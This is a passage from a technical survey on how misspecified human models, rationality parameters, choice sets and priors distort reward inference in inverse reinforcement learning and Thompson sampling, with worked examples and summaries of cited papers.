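In the first row, the learner overestimates the shopper's options and becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. If it then shops for them, it loses 2 on every trip. In the third row, it underestimates their options and learns nothing. Its choices are then no better than a coin toss, which loses 1 per trip on average, but its estimate still reflects its uncertainty, so it could ask the shopper.

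*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) proves a general version of this contrast for a perfectly rational demonstrator. In the worst case, a learner that assumes the demonstrator had too many options gives probability 1 to a wrong reward, while one that assumes too few keeps its prior. The intended application is assistive robot arms that people steer with a joystick. A user who wants the robot to carry coffee upright may be unable to avoid spilling three quarters of it. A learner that thinks the user could have made any movement infers that they wanted to spill it.

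Freedman and colleagues measured the harm in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. The learner had to infer how much the person minded lava and how they valued each extra step. For each kind of error, they drew 24 random pairs of choice sets, one that the person had and one that the learner assumed the person had. The person showed the highest-reward path in their own set. Regret here means the true reward lost compared with a learner that knows the person's real options, so it is negative if the mistake helps. "Best path" means the best one in either set.

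| Could the person show the best path? | Options the learner assumes | Mean regret | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 | not reported |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 | not reported |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The first two rows show equal and opposite effects because swapping the real set of paths with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, as long as the person would show the same path from either set. A learner that is equally likely to make either mistake therefore loses nothing on average. Assuming extra options can even help, because the learner then infers that the person rejected more bad paths and gives the right reward a higher probability.

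The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so most mistakes did not change the policy enough to matter. In the last row, one of the 24 cases accounts for half of the mean regret. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of error can be disastrous, but gives only a rough estimate of the average regret it causes.

In the disastrous cases, the learner inferred the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person can show only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner leaves out the worse path and wrongly assumes that the person could have taken several shorter paths with less lava. The chosen path is then the longest and has the most lava of all the paths the learner considers, so it infers that the person likes both extra steps and lava. If the learner had also considered the worse path, it would have had evidence that the person avoided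 some lava, but it could still have wrongly inferred that they like extra steps.

A fifth grid tested a more natural mistake. The person took "goal" to mean the place where the path must end, so they considered only paths that ended there and demonstrated a long one through some lava. The learner wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. This assumption alone led to a regret of 0.67.

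Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the demonstrator had too many options rather than too few, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend the reverse. Jonnavittula and Losey also prove that assuming too many makes the learner overconfident, but in the first two rows of Freedman and colleagues' experiment, the learner was usually overconfident when it assumed too few.

The disagreement about confidence comes from the assumption of perfect rationality. Suppose the shop also sells peanuts in a gift tin, worth 5 to a shopper who likes flashiness and 1 to one who wants value. The shopper sees all three products and chooses the flashy pack. Not choosing the tin is evidence against a taste for flashiness, and a learner that accounts for it gives that taste a probability of 0.52. A learner that overlooks the tin gives it 0.88, so assuming too few options has made it overconfident. The proof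 excludes this case because a perfectly rational shopper would never buy the flashy pack, choosing the tin if they liked flashiness and the dull pack if they wanted value.

The advice is easier to reconcile for regret. In Freedman and colleagues' table, the large reduction comes from adding options that the person had, which lowers mean regret from 2.06 to 0.23 when the best path was out of reach. In the coffee example, the harm came from adding options that the person did not have. The learner should therefore include every option the person had and be wary of adding others.

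Demonstrators seldom show their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt a cup of coffee or turn it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that the user will turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method therefore constructs the missing alternatives from the demonstrations. It adds noise to each movement, or replaces it with a similar one that needs fewer or steadier joystick commands, and assumes that the user could have made these movements too. The original movement spills less coffee than the altered versions, so the learner infers that the user wants the cup upright.

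Jonnavittula and Losey tested their method on ten students, each of whom gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks that the controls made impossible to do properly. The method recovered the intended reward weights more accurately and with lower regret than a learner that assumed every movement was possible or one that considered only noisy copies of the demonstrations. The sample was small, and they acknowledge that the settings for generating alternatives may need adjusting for each environment.

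### How reliably the person chooses

The rationality parameter β determines how much the learner reads into each choice. Suppose a person prefers either tea or coffee by exactly 1, and the learner has to find out which. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of tea by e^β, and each cup of coffee divides them by the same factor. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by

β × (cups of tea − cups of coffee)

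A learner that doubles β needs half as large a lead to reach the same confidence. Suppose the person prefers tea and has a β of 0.5, so they take coffee 38% of the time. The learner initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person preferring tea.

| β the learner assumes | Probability of preferring tea after one coffee | Coffees in a row before coffee looks more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 22 |
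| 0.5 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1 |

If the learner overestimates β, one mistake by the demonstrator is enough to overturn a correct prior. If it underestimates β, it keeps its prior for too long, which is harmful only if the prior is wrong. With enough cups, tea will take the lead and every learner in the table will settle on it.

This fits with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward when the learner knows the person's policy exactly. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give a formula in which β appears only as a scale factor. For a single repeated choice, the estimated reward of each action is

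(1 / β) × (log of its frequency − average log frequency over all actions) + a constant

With only a few observations, however, the frequencies are unreliable and the prior still matters. β then determines how much weight the data get relative to the prior, and this can change which action looks best.

The result also requires the scale of the reward to be free. Suppose a person prefers tea by 1 unit, and a learner that assumes half the correct β infers a preference of 2 units. If making tea has a known penalty of 1.5 units, the learner will make it and lose 0.5 units, and more data will not correct this.

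*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) tests what happens when the learner assumes the wrong rationality parameter in a setting with two kinds of feedback. A person watching a robot can correct its path or switch it off. Switching it off suggests that none of the available corrections was good enough, for instance because they all led through lava. A separate parameter, β₀, sets how reliably the person picks the better kind of feedback. The simulated people had several true values of β₀, including 0, while the learner assumed values from 0 to 10. The results are averages over 50 random rewards.

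The damage was greatest when the person chose between the two kinds of feedback at random and the learner assumed that the choice meant something. The learner's beliefs then moved far from what the correct parameter would have given, and expected regret was high. When the parameter's true value was 2.5 or more, assuming a wrong value had little effect on the learner's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that ignoring the choice of feedback type is safer if the person seems bad at making it.

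The correct β₀ did not always give the lowest regret. Jeon and colleagues explain that the true value determines how often each kind of feedback occurs, and that matching it does not guarantee the smallest loss. Their measure probably contributes to this, because it averages regret over the posterior, as if the learner drew one reward at random from its beliefs and acted on it. Such a learner can benefit from overconfidence. Suppose a person with β = 1 is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, the preferred drink has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the learner sees the person choose a drink once. With the correct β, the learner gives a probability of 73% to the drink it saw being the preferred one, and if it samples from this belief it pours the wrong drink 39% of the time. With a much higher β, it always pours the drink it saw and is wrong only 27% of the time. A learner that maximised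 expected reward would pour the drink it saw in both cases, so the wrong β would not help it.

The learner doesn't have to guess β if it can watch the person in a task where their reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists Ghosal and colleagues (2022) among the researchers who have used such tasks to estimate how people behave, including how reliably they choose.

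### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

Someone who knows that a learner is watching may choose actions to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan (2019), analyses what happens when the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching. A literal person does what they want, while a pedagogic one picks the most informative behaviour.

Suppose half of all people like only tea and half like tea and coffee equally. Someone who likes both takes each drink half the time if they are literal, but always takes coffee if they are pedagogic, to show that they like it. The learner sees a person take one cup of tea and can then remove the coffee machine. Removing it gains 1 if the person likes only tea and loses 3 if they like both.

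A learner that assumes literal behaviour assigns a probability of two thirds to "only tea" and keeps the machine, because removing it would lose 0.33 on average. A learner that assumes teaching assigns "only tea" a probability of one and removes the machine. The table gives the average gain per person, including those who take coffee.

| Person | Learner expects literal behaviour | Learner expects teaching |
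|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | −0.25 |
| Pedagogic | 0 | 0.50 |

The outcome is worse if the learner mistakes a literal person for a teacher than if it mistakes a teacher for a literal person. This holds more generally when the person and the learner share a reward and each responds as well as possible to the behaviour it expects. A learner that expects literal behaviour already does as well as it can with a literal person, so expecting teaching cannot improve the result. A person who teaches chooses behaviour that helps such a learner at least as much as literal behaviour would.

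This comparison measures outcomes, not how much is lost through each mistake. In the example, failing to recognize that the demonstrator is teaching forgoes a gain of 0.50, while wrongly assuming that they are teaching loses 0.25. If most people do teach, assuming that they do can still be the better choice.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

If every fixed model of the demonstrator is somewhat wrong, the learner could instead learn from examples how behaviour relates to reward. Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network on behaviour for which the true reward is known, then use it to predict the reward of any state from new behaviour. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the training data contain rewards as well as behaviour. Under certain technical conditions, the prediction approaches the posterior mean reward as the data grow.

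In one experiment with a simulated robot arm, a hand only gestured towards the place where an object should go, without moving the object. Performance was the object's average closeness to its goal, where 0 means no progress and 1 means that it is at the goal. The supervised method scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three methods that treat gestures as attempts at the task scored about 0.

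In an easier task, the robot's hand only had to reach a point, but the demonstrator consistently circled the wrong one. The supervised method scored 0.930. The other three methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81, meaning the hand ended up further from the goal than it started. A consistent mistake does little harm if the learner has seen how it relates to the true goal.

A drawback of the method is that it needs labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with up to 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task, the method scored 0.495 on reaching, but the same amount of data was almost useless for moving objects, where it scored 0.018. The labelled states also had to cover everywhere the new policy might go. Otherwise the network could predict high rewards in places where it had no data,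 and the policy would exploit those predictions.

The guarantee assumes that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiments do not test what happens when a real person has different habits. Labels are also hard to get for the rewards that matter most, because people often cannot state their own trade-offs exactly.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

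A person new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. If the learner assumes that the person already knows their tastes, it will mistake this exploration for a preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what the learner can still infer under two assumptions about how the person improves.

The weaker assumption requires only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The learner can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice, which adds at most one step's loss to the person's total. But it cannot recover the rest of the reward. A person who always watches thrillers may like only thrillers or like every genre equally. If thrillers become unavailable, the learner has no basis for choosing among the other genres.

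The stronger assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational given their current beliefs, and that these beliefs approach the truth. The learner can then apply the earlier frequency formula to the whole record, because early exploration makes up a shrinking share of it. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the learner's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root.

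This requires the learner to know β and to have seen the person take every action at least once. The error bound also grows as the rarest action becomes rarer, so a person who seldom makes mistakes reveals little about how bad the worse options are. These results are proved but not tested in experiments, and the weaker assumption is more realistic for many people.

### Declaring how far from optimal a demonstrator is

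*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no probability model. For each demonstrator, the learner needs only ε, an upper limit on how much reward that person loses compared with optimal behaviour. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss is within that demonstrator's limit.

Suppose the rewards for tea and coffee are at least 0 and add up to 1, and the true reward for tea is 0.4 higher. A person who chooses tea 80% of the time loses 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per choice on average. Let D be the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee. The rewards that remain possible depend on the declared limit as follows.

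| Declared limit ε | Values of D that survive | Is the true value of 0.4 among them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.25 | No |
| 0.10 | −0.13 to 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.30 | −0.38 to 1 | Yes |

If the limit on a person's loss per choice is set too low, it assumes they are more skilled than they are and rules out the true reward function. A limit that is too high keeps the true reward function but leaves more candidates. Adding valid limits for other demonstrators can only narrow the set, and even a poor demonstrator can help. For example, a person who takes tea 30% of the time loses 0.28 per choice, so a limit of 0.30 is valid for them and rules out any D above 0.43.

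Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving rewards can identify optimal behaviour in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. In the second, no demonstrator needs to be nearly optimal, but their behaviour must be varied enough, and their limits tight enough, to rule out every seriously wrong reward. They also construct datasets on which their method recovers optimal behaviour while two standard methods keep falling short of it by at least a fixed amount. One of these fits a maximum entropy model with a separate β for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of demonstrators. The constructed datasets don't show how common such failures are.

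The method requires valid limits, which are difficult to identify when nobody knows the true reward. It also returns a set of rewards, often including a constant one, so the learner needs another rule for choosing among them.

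## Wrong priors: centre, spread and missing hypotheses

Even with the right behavioural model, a learner can infer the wrong reward if its prior has the wrong centre, spread or correlations, or leaves out the true reward. Little research on inverse reinforcement learning examines these errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, analyses what happens with unlimited data and describes its comments on known priors over rewards as "fairly preliminary". Most of the exact results come from simpler problems in which the learner sees rewards directly.

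### How a Gaussian prior weighs the evidence

The effect of a prior is easiest to calculate when all the uncertainty follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose the learner's prior for the reward r of some option has mean m and variance v. The demonstrations provide a reading x, which equals r plus noise with variance n. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of r is proportional to

exp(−(r − m)² / 2v) × exp(−(x − r)² / 2n)

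This product is highest where (m − r) / v + (x − r) / n = 0. The peak of a normal distribution is also its mean, so solving for r gives

posterior mean = m + w (x − m), where w = v / (v + n)

The learner moves its estimate from the prior mean m toward the reading x by a fraction w of the difference x − m. This fraction depends only on the ratio of the prior variance v to the noise variance n. Assuming a prior variance four times too large therefore shifts the estimate by the same amount as assuming a noise variance four times too small.

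If every option has the same prior and the same noise, w is the same for all of them. The posterior means then have the same order as the readings for any v, so a learner that takes the option with the highest mean loses nothing by getting v wrong. A wrong v can change the order if the demonstrations measure some options better than others. It can also matter when one alternative has a known value, because that value stays fixed while the estimates of the other options shrink towards the prior mean.

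Suppose options A and B both have a prior mean of 0 and a true prior variance of 1. The demonstrator has often dealt with A, so the reading of 1.0 for A has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They have rarely dealt with B, so the reading of 2.5 for B has noise with a standard deviation of 2. The correct weights are 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 for A and 1 / 5 = 0.2 for B.

| Standard deviation of the learner's prior | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice between A and B | Choice if it can also take a sure 0.3 |
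|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | A | The sure 0.3 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.50 | A | A |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.16 | B | B |

The wide prior leads the learner to take B, which loses 0.3 in expectation. The narrow prior does no harm if the learner must choose between A and B, but if a sure 0.3 is on offer, the learner rejects A and loses 0.5 in expectation. Any prior standard deviation between about 0.33 and 1.5 leads to the right choice in both situations.

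These readings are only one case, so the next table gives the learner's average reward over all the true rewards and readings that the correct prior and the noise would produce.

| Standard deviation of the learner's prior | Average reward from A or B | Average reward from A, B or a sure 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Which error is worse depends on the options available. When the learner has to choose between A and B, it loses 17% of the available reward with the wide prior and only 5% with the narrow one. The wide prior barely shrinks B's noisy reading, which exposes the learner to the optimiser's curse. The narrow prior shrinks both estimates too much but still gives A's reading more weight than B's. When the sure option is also available, the learner loses 40% with the narrow prior and 8% with the wide one. With the narrow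 prior, it puts so little weight on its readings that it rarely gives up a certain reward for A or B. If the sure option were worth less than the prior mean, the narrow prior would instead make the learner choose it too rarely.

If the prior mean is too high by d, the posterior mean is too high by (1 − w)d. In the example, that is 0.2d for A and 0.8d for B, so a prior that is too optimistic favours the option the learner knows least about. With d = 1, the estimates become 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, and the learner wrongly takes B, as it would for any d above 0.5. If the weights were equal, all the estimates would rise by the same amount, and only a comparison with an alternative whose value is already known could go wrong.

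More data corrects a wrong centre, but the correction is slower when the prior is also too narrow. After k readings, a share n / (n + kv) of the error remains, where n is the noise variance of a reading and v is the variance of the prior. For option B, the error halves after four readings if the prior has the correct variance of 1, but only after a hundred if its standard deviation is 0.2 (a variance of 0.04).

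### Inferring the beliefs of someone who is still learning

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) comes closest to testing a wrong prior spread on inferred values. The demonstrator plays slot machines and gradually finds out which ones pay best. The learner sees which machines the demonstrator plays but not what they pay, and tries to infer how much better the demonstrator currently believes one machine is than another.

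In one version, the demonstrator plays machine a with probability

q = Φ((μ − κ) / σ)

where μ is the demonstrator's current estimate for that machine, σ is their uncertainty about it, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ is a number that makes the probabilities of all the machines add up to 1. If the learner knows q, it can turn the formula round to get μ = κ + σ Φ⁻¹(q). The unknown κ cancels when it subtracts one machine's estimate from another's. The learner must still know σ, which it calculates from the demonstrator's prior variance and the number of times they have played each machine.

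If the learner assumes a prior variance four times the true value, its σ starts at twice the correct value, and every gap it infers is also twice as large as it should be. This error fades as the demonstrator gains experience. If the noise in a machine's payouts has the same variance as the true prior, σ is only 3.6% too large after ten plays of that machine. When Petriconi and colleagues gave the learner prior variances between a quarter and four times the true value, the inferred gaps were most wrong in the early rounds and when the incorrect variance was for the best machine. The method measures every gap from the machine the demonstrator played most, which is usually the best one, so an error there affects all the gaps.

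Doubling every gap leaves the machines in the right order. A wrong variance for just one machine can change the order. Uneven play can also change it, because the error fades faster for machines the demonstrator plays often.

### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

In a bandit problem, the learner picks one of several options each round and sees only that option's reward. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simple way to balance trying out options against using the best one. Each round, the learner draws one possible set of rewards from its posterior, picks the option that is best in that draw, and updates the posterior with the reward it receives. It therefore picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option being the best, and it experiments less as it becomes more certain.

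Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare two learners that use Thompson sampling, one with the true prior and one with a wrong prior. They measure how far apart the priors are by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the mean rewards of the best and worst options never differ by more than B, then over H rounds the wrong prior costs at most

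2 × H² × (total variation distance) × B

The proof follows the two learners through a run. Call the distance between their priors ε.

1. After seeing the same history, the learners have posteriors that differ by at most 2ε on average.
2. Each learner acts on a single draw from its posterior, so the probability that they pick different options in a given round is also at most 2ε on average.
3. Over H rounds, the probability that they ever part ways is at most 2Hε.
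4. A learner that parts ways can lose at most B in every round, or HB in total.

The bound grows with the square of the number of rounds, because a longer run gives the learners more chances to diverge and more reward to lose if they do. For 10 rounds, a range of 1 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 2 × 10² × 0.01 = 2, out of a possible total of 10. At 50 rounds the bound reaches 50, which is the most the learner could lose anyway.

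No general bound based on this distance could be much tighter. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, some pairs of priors lead to a loss of nearly H²ε / 2, a quarter of the upper bound. This worst case requires a long run, many more options than rounds, and an ε much smaller than 1 / H. A variant of Thompson sampling that takes k draws and picks the option with the highest value in any of them is up to k times as sensitive to the prior, and both bounds are k times as large.

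The bound does not distinguish a prior that is too narrow from one that is too wide. In the example with A and B, priors with standard deviations of 0.2 and 5 are both off by a factor of five, and for each option both have a total variation distance of 0.65 from the correct prior. Yet the learner lost 5% with one prior and 17% with the other when it had to choose between A and B, and the order reversed when it could take a sure reward. At such a large distance, the bound would not limit the loss anyway.

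One of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations shows the effect of too wide a prior. It had 20 options and 16 possible sets of rewards, each with a different best option. Four sets had a probability of 0.225 each, and the other twelve had 1/120 each. A learner with the correct prior spread its first picks almost entirely over four options, while one that considered all 16 sets equally likely spread them over 16. These probabilities imply that the first pick is the best option about 20% of the time with the correct prior and about 6% of the time with the uniform prior. Learning the prior from earlier problems eventually closed most of this gap.

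### Wrong correlations

A prior over several options also describes how their rewards vary together. Suppose three options each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the rewards of the first two have a correlation of 0.9. The learner gets a reading of −2 for the first option, with a noise variance of 1. Its estimate for the first option falls to −1, and its estimate for the second should fall to −0.9. A learner that treats the options as independent leaves its estimate for the second at 0, the same as for the third. If it then picks the second over the third, its expected loss is 0.9.

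The opposite mistake can also harm decisions. If the first two options are unrelated, a learner that assumes a correlation of 0.9 will avoid the second after a low reading for the first. It would even accept a sure reward of −0.5 over the second option, which has an expected reward of 0.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested this with six options in two groups of three. Rewards had a correlation of 0.9 within each group and none between the groups. The learners faced 10,000 problems of ten rounds each, all drawn from the same prior. One learner used the correct prior. Another used a fixed prior with the wrong means and no correlations. A third estimated the means from earlier problems but assumed no correlations, and a fourth estimated the means, variances and correlations.

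Both learners that estimated the prior soon outperformed the one with the fixed wrong prior. After 5,000 problems of exploration, the learner that had estimated the correlations did about as well as the one with the correct prior, while the learner that had estimated only the means levelled off well below them. Simchowitz and colleagues present this as evidence for estimating more than the mean of a prior. It is specifically evidence about correlations, because the learner that estimated only the means already assumed the correct variance for each option. In another simulation, the fixed prior had the wrong means, variances ten times too large and no correlations, so we can't tell which of these errors caused its poor result.

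Learning correlations takes data from many earlier problems. In Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantee, the number of earlier problems needed grows with the fourth power of the number of options, so doubling the options requires 16 times as many problems. If the learner already knows the variances and correlations, the number grows with the square, so doubling the options requires four times as many.

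In inverse reinforcement learning, correlations also arise during inference, even if the prior has none. Consider again the robot whose two sensors always agreed during training. Suppose its prior gives each sensor's weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it learns from the demonstrations that the two weights sum to 1. Each weight then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and the correlation between them is −1, because if one is higher, the other must be lower by the same amount.

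Now suppose the robot stores only the means and variances. If a later demonstration shows that the first weight is 1, the second must be 0. The robot keeps the second at 0.5, so it assigns a value of 1.5 to a square where both sensors respond, although it had already learned that such squares are worth 1. Even before that demonstration, it calculates a standard deviation of 1 for the sum of the weights, which it actually knows exactly, so it is too unsure about squares where both sensors respond. It also calculates a standard deviation of 1 for the difference between the weights, where the correct figure is 1.41. This makes it too sure when it compares a square where only the first sensor responds with one where only the second does.

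### When the learner chooses its own data

A learner can correct a bad prior only if it sees evidence against that prior. In a bandit problem, the prior influences which options the learner tries, and so what evidence it gets. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyses how much this matters as a function of p, the prior probability of the true model, in a problem with two options and two candidate models of the rewards.

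In the difficult case, one option gives a reward of 1 with probability slightly above one half under the true model and slightly below one half under its rival. The other option gives that reward with probability one half under both models, so choosing it yields no information about which model is correct. A learner that believes the rival model picks this second option, and it tries the informative one with probability only p in each round.

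Over T rounds, Thompson sampling's largest possible regret is of order √(T / p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. With 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constant factors, this is 1,000 for p = 0.01 and 10 for p = 0.99. Liu and Li prove matching lower bounds, so only the constants in these formulas can be improved. They conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little.

A low prior probability on the truth does not always do this much damage. If a learner spreads its prior over a thousand similar rewards, each gets very little probability, but evidence for the true reward also supports those most like it, and nearly the same actions are best under those rewards too. Liu and Li's worst case lacks this structure, and they note that their results are compatible with earlier proofs that Thompson sampling does well with uninformative priors.

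*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the learner almost never discovers its mistake. A safe option succeeds 50% of the time. A risky option's success rate is equally likely to be 75% or 25%, but the learner's prior gives the 75% rate a probability of only 1 / T², where T is the number of rounds.

With 100 rounds, that probability is 1 in 10,000. Thompson sampling tries the risky option only if it draws the better version from its posterior, which has at most a 1% chance of happening during the whole run. The risky option is the better one half the time, and the learner then loses 0.25 in nearly every round. A learner with the correct prior would try the risky option early and soon find out which version it had.

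A longer run would eventually correct this learner if its prior stayed the same, but in the example, longer runs come with more extreme priors. Cai and colleagues use this difference to reconcile such results with proofs that Thompson sampling overcomes any fixed prior that does not rule out the truth. Those proofs keep the problem the same as the run gets longer, whereas the worst-case results are for the hardest problem at each run length.

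Cai and colleagues also prove an upper bound. With K options and rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss per round is at most

√(K log K / 2T) + √(K × D / 2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's prior from the true one, for a single option. The first term shrinks as the run gets longer and the second does not. In Simchowitz and colleagues' bound, by contrast, the loss per round grows with the length of the run.

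Unlike total variation distance, this divergence treats narrow and wide priors differently. If the true standard deviation is 1, the divergence is 10.4 for a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 1.1 for one with a standard deviation of 5. The narrow prior has the larger divergence because it gives very little probability to rewards that are fairly common. Both figures are too large for the bound to limit the loss, and an upper bound cannot prove that the narrow prior loses more. But the difference fits the example, where the learner never tried the risky option because it was so sure that the option was bad. The bound assumes that the options' rewards are independent, so it does not cover wrong correlations.

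### What carries over to inferred rewards

A learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning usually receives its demonstrations before it acts, so its prior doesn't affect the data. The loss from a wrong prior then no longer grows with the square of the number of decisions.

If the behavioural model is right, the first step of Simchowitz and colleagues' proof still applies, so the learner's posterior differs from the correct one by at most 2ε on average. The difference in reward between two options lies between −B and B, so replacing one posterior with the other changes the expected difference by at most 2B times the distance between the posteriors. A learner that takes the option with the highest posterior mean therefore loses at most 4εB per decision on average. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is at most 0.4 over ten decisions, compared with 2 for the bandit. The bandit bound does not cover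 this learner, because a tiny change in the posterior can switch which option has the highest mean.

Part of Liu and Li's argument also applies here. They show that the average of 1 / (posterior probability of the true model) stays at its starting value however much data arrives, and they note that a similar property holds for Bayesian updating in general. So the probability of the true reward has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior value. If the prior gives the true reward a substantial probability, correct inference will seldom make that probability very small. This guarantee fails if the behavioural model is wrong, as with the person who took tea every morning because the coffee machine was broken.

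In other ways, inferred rewards leave the learner worse off than a bandit. The demonstrator may never reveal anything about some option, as with the lava that was absent from the training maps, and the learner's estimate of its value then depends only on the prior. A bandit sees the low reward when it tries a bad option, but a learner that acts on an inferred reward may never find out how good the result was. In that case, experience won't correct its prior unless someone provides more demonstrations or feedback.

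### When the true reward is missing

If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, none of these bounds limits long-run loss. A prior that leaves out a reward that is correct 1% of the time is only 0.01 from the true distribution in total variation distance, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. When no candidate is correct, more data generally favours the candidate that predicts the data best, which may not be the one that leads to the best decisions.

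*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies what Thompson sampling does in this situation. Its candidate models make wrong predictions about outcomes, so changing their prior probabilities would not make any of them correct. In one example, a seller learning about demand is wrong about how strongly buyers react to price. The numbers below illustrate this example with two candidate models and two possible markets.

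| | Average sales at a price of 6 | Average sales at a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the high-demand model | 6 | 8 |
| Prediction of the low-demand model | 2 | 4 |
| Actual sales in market 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Actual sales in market 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The high-demand model recommends a price of 6, where it predicts revenue of 36, compared with 32 at a price of 4. The low-demand model recommends 4, where it predicts 16, compared with 12 at a price of 6. In market 1, buyers react less to price than either model assumes. Sales are closer to the high-demand prediction when the seller charges 6, and closer to the low-demand prediction when the seller charges 4. Each price thus produces evidence for the model that recommends it, and the seller eventually settles permanently on one of the two, depending on chance. A seller who settles on 4 earns 22 per period, instead of the 27 available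 at 6.

In market 2, buyers react more to price than the models predict, and each price produces evidence against the model under which it is best. The seller therefore keeps switching between prices, even with unlimited data. With these numbers, the seller uses each price about half the time, which costs an average of 2.5 per period compared with always charging 4. In a third kind of market, one model fits better at both prices, and the seller settles on that model's price whether or not it is the more profitable one.

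Dai and colleagues find that these patterns depend mainly on which model each action's results support, and that they also appear under other rules that use a posterior to choose actions. A learner that infers rewards can enter the same kind of loop if its actions affect what it observes next. For example, a film service that recommends only thrillers collects little data on how people react to other films.

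To get out of the loop, the learner must notice that none of its candidates fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose a way to do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. In their example, a person pushes down the arm of a household robot carrying a cup, because they want cups kept close to the table. The robot doesn't consider distance to the table, so an ordinary learner would take the push as evidence about something else.

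Their method infers the rationality parameter β together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. A high β fits best when some candidate reward explains the person's behaviour well, and a low β fits best when the behaviour looks almost random under every candidate. When β is low, the behaviour is only weak evidence about the reward.

The person who wants the hottest drink on offer shows how this helps. The learner considers only the two candidates from the start: tea worth 2 and coffee 0, or tea worth 0 and coffee 1. Over ten mornings, each drink is the hotter one five times, so the person takes each five times. A learner that fixes β at 1 and starts with equal odds becomes 96% sure that the person prefers coffee, only because the coffee preference is weaker and so fits an even split less badly.

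If the learner instead starts with β = 0 and β = 1 equally likely, then after the same ten mornings it gives β = 0 a probability of 86%, and gives only a 56% probability that the person prefers coffee. Its hypotheses still leave out temperature, but it is no longer confident in a wrong answer.

Bobu and colleagues applied the method to demonstrations and physical corrections on a seven-joint robot arm, including in a study with human participants. They acknowledge testing it only on planning movements, with small sets of candidate rewards. A more basic problem is that a wrong candidate can sometimes explain the behaviour fairly well. If coffee were the hotter drink on nine of the ten mornings, the person would take it nine times. The same learner would then assign a probability of 89% to β = 1 and 95% to the person preferring coffee. It would pour the wrong drink whenever tea was hotter.

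Giving the learner a richer set of candidates makes it more likely to miss that the right one is absent, because some candidate will usually fit a small amount of behaviour. Bobu and colleagues expect that it would take much more, and more varied, input to reveal that no single candidate explains all the behaviour. A low β is also ambiguous, since it could come from a careless person with an ordinary preference for tea or coffee. In either case the learner mostly disregards the person's behaviour and relies on its prior, so the robot that does not understand the push will keep carrying the cup too high.

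## When wrong confidence changes what the agent does

A learner that maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more about the reward function needs only that function's posterior mean. The spread around the mean matters when the learner can ask a question, let a person overrule it, guard against bad outcomes or choose its next demonstration.

### Why the mean can be enough

Ramachandran and Amir proved this from the fact that a policy's return is linear in the reward. Fix a policy π, and let w(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Its return is

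J(π) = Σ w(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The weights w depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore just replaces each reward with its mean:

E[J(π)] = Σ w(s, a) E[R(s, a)]

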